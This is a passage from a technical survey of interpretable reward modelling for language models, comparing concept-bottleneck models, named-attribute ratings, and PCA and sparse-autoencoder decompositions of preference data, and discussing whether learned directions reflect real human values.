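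Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, list several problems with ArmoRM. Some of its attributes repeat each other, the ratings are spread unevenly over the datasets, and the study never tested whether the attribute scores were accurate. Their own model, CB-RM, is a concept bottleneck that works in four steps:

1. A language model, LLaMA-2 7B, turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
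2. A one-layer network predicts the answer's score on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each concept it gives a mean and a variance, so the model also records how unsure it is.
3. Another one-layer network reads the prompt and produces a weight for each concept.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the ten scores.

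The concept labels are comparisons too, such as which of two answers is more honest. Labelling every pair on ten concepts would be expensive, so CB-RM buys labels in batches of 320 and retrains after each batch. Laguna and colleagues compared four rules for choosing what to buy. One picks pairs and concepts at random, and another picks the comparisons with the highest variance. A third adapts the method of Chauhan and colleagues, and favours concepts that are uncertain and would also change the reward. The last uses expected information gain, which in its standard form is:

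gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model each give a probability that the first of two answers is more honest. If both give 50%, the label provides no evidence about which version is right, so the information gain is zero. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, but each version alone has only 0.29 bits. The gain is the difference, about 0.71 bits, so the label would be strong evidence about which version is right. A rule based only on the average prediction would treat the two cases alike.

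Over five runs, expected information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores fastest, followed by the adapted rule. Choosing by variance made little difference. The predicted preferences were about equally accurate under all four rules, so a designer who monitors only preference accuracy could miss a large difference in how well the concept scores match their names.

The experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to capture what people want, because Laguna and colleagues calculated the "preferred" answer as a weighted sum of concept labels supplied by GPT-4o. The ten concepts therefore determined the preference by construction, just as the signs that radiologists look for determine an arthritis grade. The researchers also compared CB-RM only with versions of itself that acquired different labels, not with an opaque reward model.

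When Laguna and colleagues replaced LLaMA-2 with the newer Llama 3, collecting more concept labels hardly helped. The model's internal variables already correlated strongly with the concepts. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 had seen the dataset during training, because the dataset came out before the model's training ended. Llama 3 may also be a better model that represents honesty and coherence more clearly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

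### Named and opaque scores on the same answers

A fair comparison needs ratings and preferences for the same answers, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which of two answers they preferred and how strongly. The researchers trained every reward model from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the overall RewardBench score, which averages four categories, and the scores for three of those categories.

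| What the model learned from | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five named attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Choices | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The five named attributes scored 0.9 points higher than plain choices, which record only which answer won. A rating on a five-point scale also records by how much, and the lead disappears when the choices include this information too. With 2,985 test pairs, chance could move a score by about half a point, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer either design on accuracy. The best score, 93.7, came from a model that learned helpfulness ratings first and then the weighted choices.

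Starting every reward model from the same language model matters because the choice of language model strongly affects the result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned each of 40 language models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into a reward model twice, once with attribute ratings and once with choices. Replacing the usual starting point, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved performance on RewardBench by 3% to 14%. The designs in the table differ by at most 1.5 points overall, so if a comparison changed both the language model and the design, readers could easily credit the wrong one for a difference in scores.

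### Directions found by decomposition

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for attributes without naming any in advance. For each of 550,000 pairs of answers, the researchers subtracted the model's internal variables for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They then applied principal component analysis to the differences, the same method that revealed the valence-like direction in Claude's emotion vectors. Each component is a direction in the model's internal space, and projecting an answer onto it gives a score.

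The mathematical argument for this method assumes that the average difference between preferred and rejected answers is zero. Reward models learn in important part from that average, so the evidence for the method is mainly its results.

The analysis produces one component for each internal variable, or 2,048 or 4,096 components depending on the model. Luo, Yang and colleagues used the 100 that accounted for the most variation, and adding more brought little improvement. Some of the 100 were good at judging particular qualities. In the smallest model, one component picked the more humorous answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward score. Choosing the best of 100 components on the test itself inflates the result, but if all 100 were guessing at random, the best would score only about 65% on the roughly 80 test pairs.

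To adapt the model to a new user, the researchers weighted the components by how well each predicted five of the user's choices. Each "user" was a set of pairs about one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. The table gives the average accuracy over five qualities. For random directions, it shows the better of two kinds where they tried both.

| Source of the internal variables | One trained score | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
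|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 2 billion parameters | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary language model, 9 billion parameters | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

Each row holds the internal variables constant, and the trained score and the components used the same preference pairs. But the trained score, unlike both sets of 100 directions, could not adapt to the five extra choices. In the smallest model, random directions account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so most of the gain comes from being able to adapt at all. The components beat the random directions in every row, which is better evidence that they capture real differences in what people prefer.

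Luo, Yang and colleagues didn't examine each component to name it. They found that component 9 of the smallest model does best on both humour and user-friendliness, but that test result doesn't establish what the component represents. They also warn that a component could capture a harmful preference without anyone noticing.

### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, in which only a few features are active at once, tend to give directions that are easier to name. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), describes training one on each of seven preference datasets. They converted both answers in each pair into lists of numbers, subtracted one from the other, and summarised the difference with 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair.

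A language model then described each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature was strong. To test the description, another model applied it to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's actual values. They repeated this procedure on two simpler decompositions of the same data. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

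| Method | Features with a reliable description, of 32 | Excluding near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| The 32 numbers that varied most | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 4.9 | 4.6 |

People could therefore reliably name about three-fifths of the autoencoder's features but fewer than a sixth of the principal components. Most of the 100 components that Luo, Yang and colleagues used may be just as hard to name, though those components came from different models.

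The 32 features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a 3-billion-parameter reward model that learned from the same choices. Since chance is 0.5, the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. But the features came from a different network, a general-purpose text model, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much predictive accuracy was lost to compression. A predictor that used all of that text model's numbers is a better baseline for this, and the features kept 84% of its improvement over chance.

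Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their text model was unlikely to detect whether an answer is right. Their features therefore can't include correctness, which appears on every list of named attributes described above.

The method did find a problem that the named lists would not have shown. On LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not fall. A named safety axis could have measured each answer's safety, but someone would still have had to discover that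 voters were choosing the unsafe ones.

Other researchers build the reward model itself from such features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses too many features for people to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o wrote their descriptions. *SparseRM* (2025) selects a small number. On a test of truthfulness, four of its top ten features concern whether a statement is correct, and another responds to jokes and pranks.

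None of these studies uses the same model to fit an opaque score, named attributes and discovered directions to the same choices. The closest are the 70-billion-parameter comparison, which has no discovered directions, and the component study, which has no named attributes.

### Looking for named attributes in ordinary reward models

A designer might not have to choose between named attributes and learned directions if the attributes could already be read from an opaque reward model. Huo and colleagues tested this with MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze finished reward models and trained a linear probe for each attribute, for example to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

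The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.6% over the six attributes in the easier version of the test. A language model of the same size without reward training averaged 75.2%. The difference was largest for harmlessness, at 90.9% against 80.4%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but do not reliably capture all the dimensions at once.

The averages probably overstate how much the probes found. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two of very different sizes scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Scores would match like this if some probes gave the most common label every time, in which case a probe that scored 90.9% on complexity would have found nothing useful.

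The two scores of 54.5% suggest that preference training can make an attribute harder to read from a model's internal variables, since language models of similar sizes without reward training scored 68.7% and 78.1% on harmlessness. If separating harmful answers from harmless ones did little to help a reward model predict the preference data, its internal variables may no longer separate them clearly.

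Huo and colleagues also propose a way to identify which attribute a reward model relies on when it scores an answer. They find the model's typical internal state for each label, such as "harmful", and measure how close its state for the answer is to each one. Using this method during training raised a language model's win rate by 5.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. But a reward model may represent harm without that affecting the score, so steering would test reliance more directly.

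### Whether a learned direction is a value

In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. They seem to have disliked irrelevant answers rather than environmentalism, because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions in the examples, and 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. An emphasis on sustainability predicts their choices very well, but a reward model that learned to penalise it might do so even when someone asks about sustainability.

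A direction inferred from data may predict people's choices well without representing a lasting value or a real group of people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call this an identification problem in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for representing people's differing preferences.

Part of the problem is mathematical. Suppose an owner's real preferences for a household robot are 0.6 × safety + 0.2 × company. An analyst who has never heard of these two axes could describe the same preferences as:

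0.4 × (safety + company) + 0.2 × (safety − company)

Each evening gets the same score under both descriptions, so no number of choices can show which pair of axes the owner has in mind. A method needs an extra rule to choose one pair. Principal component analysis requires perpendicular directions that capture as much variation as possible, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to produce descriptions with few active features. These rules are convenient, but people's values may not satisfy them.

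Predictive accuracy doesn't determine how many axes to use either. When Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to 128, the features predicted choices no better on average. Yet on one dataset, the number of distinct features with reliable descriptions rose from 24 to 72. An analyst could defend using either 32 or 128 features, but would get a very different picture of what the annotators cared about depending on the choice.

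Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing whether a component reappears in new samples of the data, whether it applies to new questions, and whether it predicts better than a few of the person's earlier answers would. They also say people should validate any value label, because a clear numerical separation does not show that the label is right.

Movva and colleagues ran some of these checks. Two runs with different random starting points produced features with similar descriptions. They also compared the features with annotators' written explanations, which the autoencoder never saw. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the annotator's explanation, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. This is good evidence that the features relate to people's reasons, but a language model judged the matches, and a third of explanations matched inactive features, which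 should have been irrelevant. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they examined interpretable, but nobody asked the annotators whether the descriptions expressed something they valued.

Ratings may not always reflect a value that the annotator holds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates three kinds of unstable rating. Some annotators have no preference but give a rating anyway, as when identical polite replies to "Hello" received very different scores. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever criterion stands out. Still others care about the issue but haven't settled on a view. If the same criterion stood out to many people, a decomposition could turn the second kind of rating into a component that looks like a value, so researchers should ask the same people again on another day, with the answers presented differently.

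Some reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these critiques with human ones and found that 20–30% of correct choices typically came with a flawed critique. This was rare in mathematics, because a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer, but a model that chooses between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. The figure may be somewhat too high, since a language model judged the critiques by their similarity to what one person had written, and a sound but different reason could count as a flaw.

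### Whether a rating measures the attribute it names

With named attributes, the designer knows what "correctness" is supposed to mean, but the ratings that train its scorer may measure something else. An annotator who likes an answer may rate it higher on all five attributes, which psychologists call the halo effect, and the ratings will then mostly reflect one general impression.

In the ratings that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected, the difference in helpfulness between two answers correlated at 0.90 with the annotators' overall preference, so it accounts for about 81% of the variation in that preference. Annotators seem to have used "more helpful" to mean something close to "better". The model that learned helpfulness alone also did at least as well as the one that learned all five attributes, so the other four added little to the ranking.

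Correctness and helpfulness ratings could correlate strongly without a halo effect, because an incorrect answer is usually less helpful. Annotators also did not treat "better" as exactly the same as "more helpful", since they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

ArmoRM had a similar problem with length. Most of its 19 attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so a longer answer tended to score higher on nearly everything. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected each attribute as follows:

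corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each attribute so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity drops to 2, while a short one that scores 3 and 1 drops to 2.5, so the short answer now ranks higher. This ranking is right if the long answer was padded. But if the question needed a long answer, the correction has penalised thoroughness on an axis still named "helpfulness".

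To separate the attributes, researchers would need pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, because more ratings of the same kind would contain the same correlations. They could take a good answer, change one date to a wrong one, and ask new annotators to rate both versions. The named axes measure different things if the rating for correctness falls while those for coherence and verbosity stay the same, but they all measure the same thing if all five ratings fall together.
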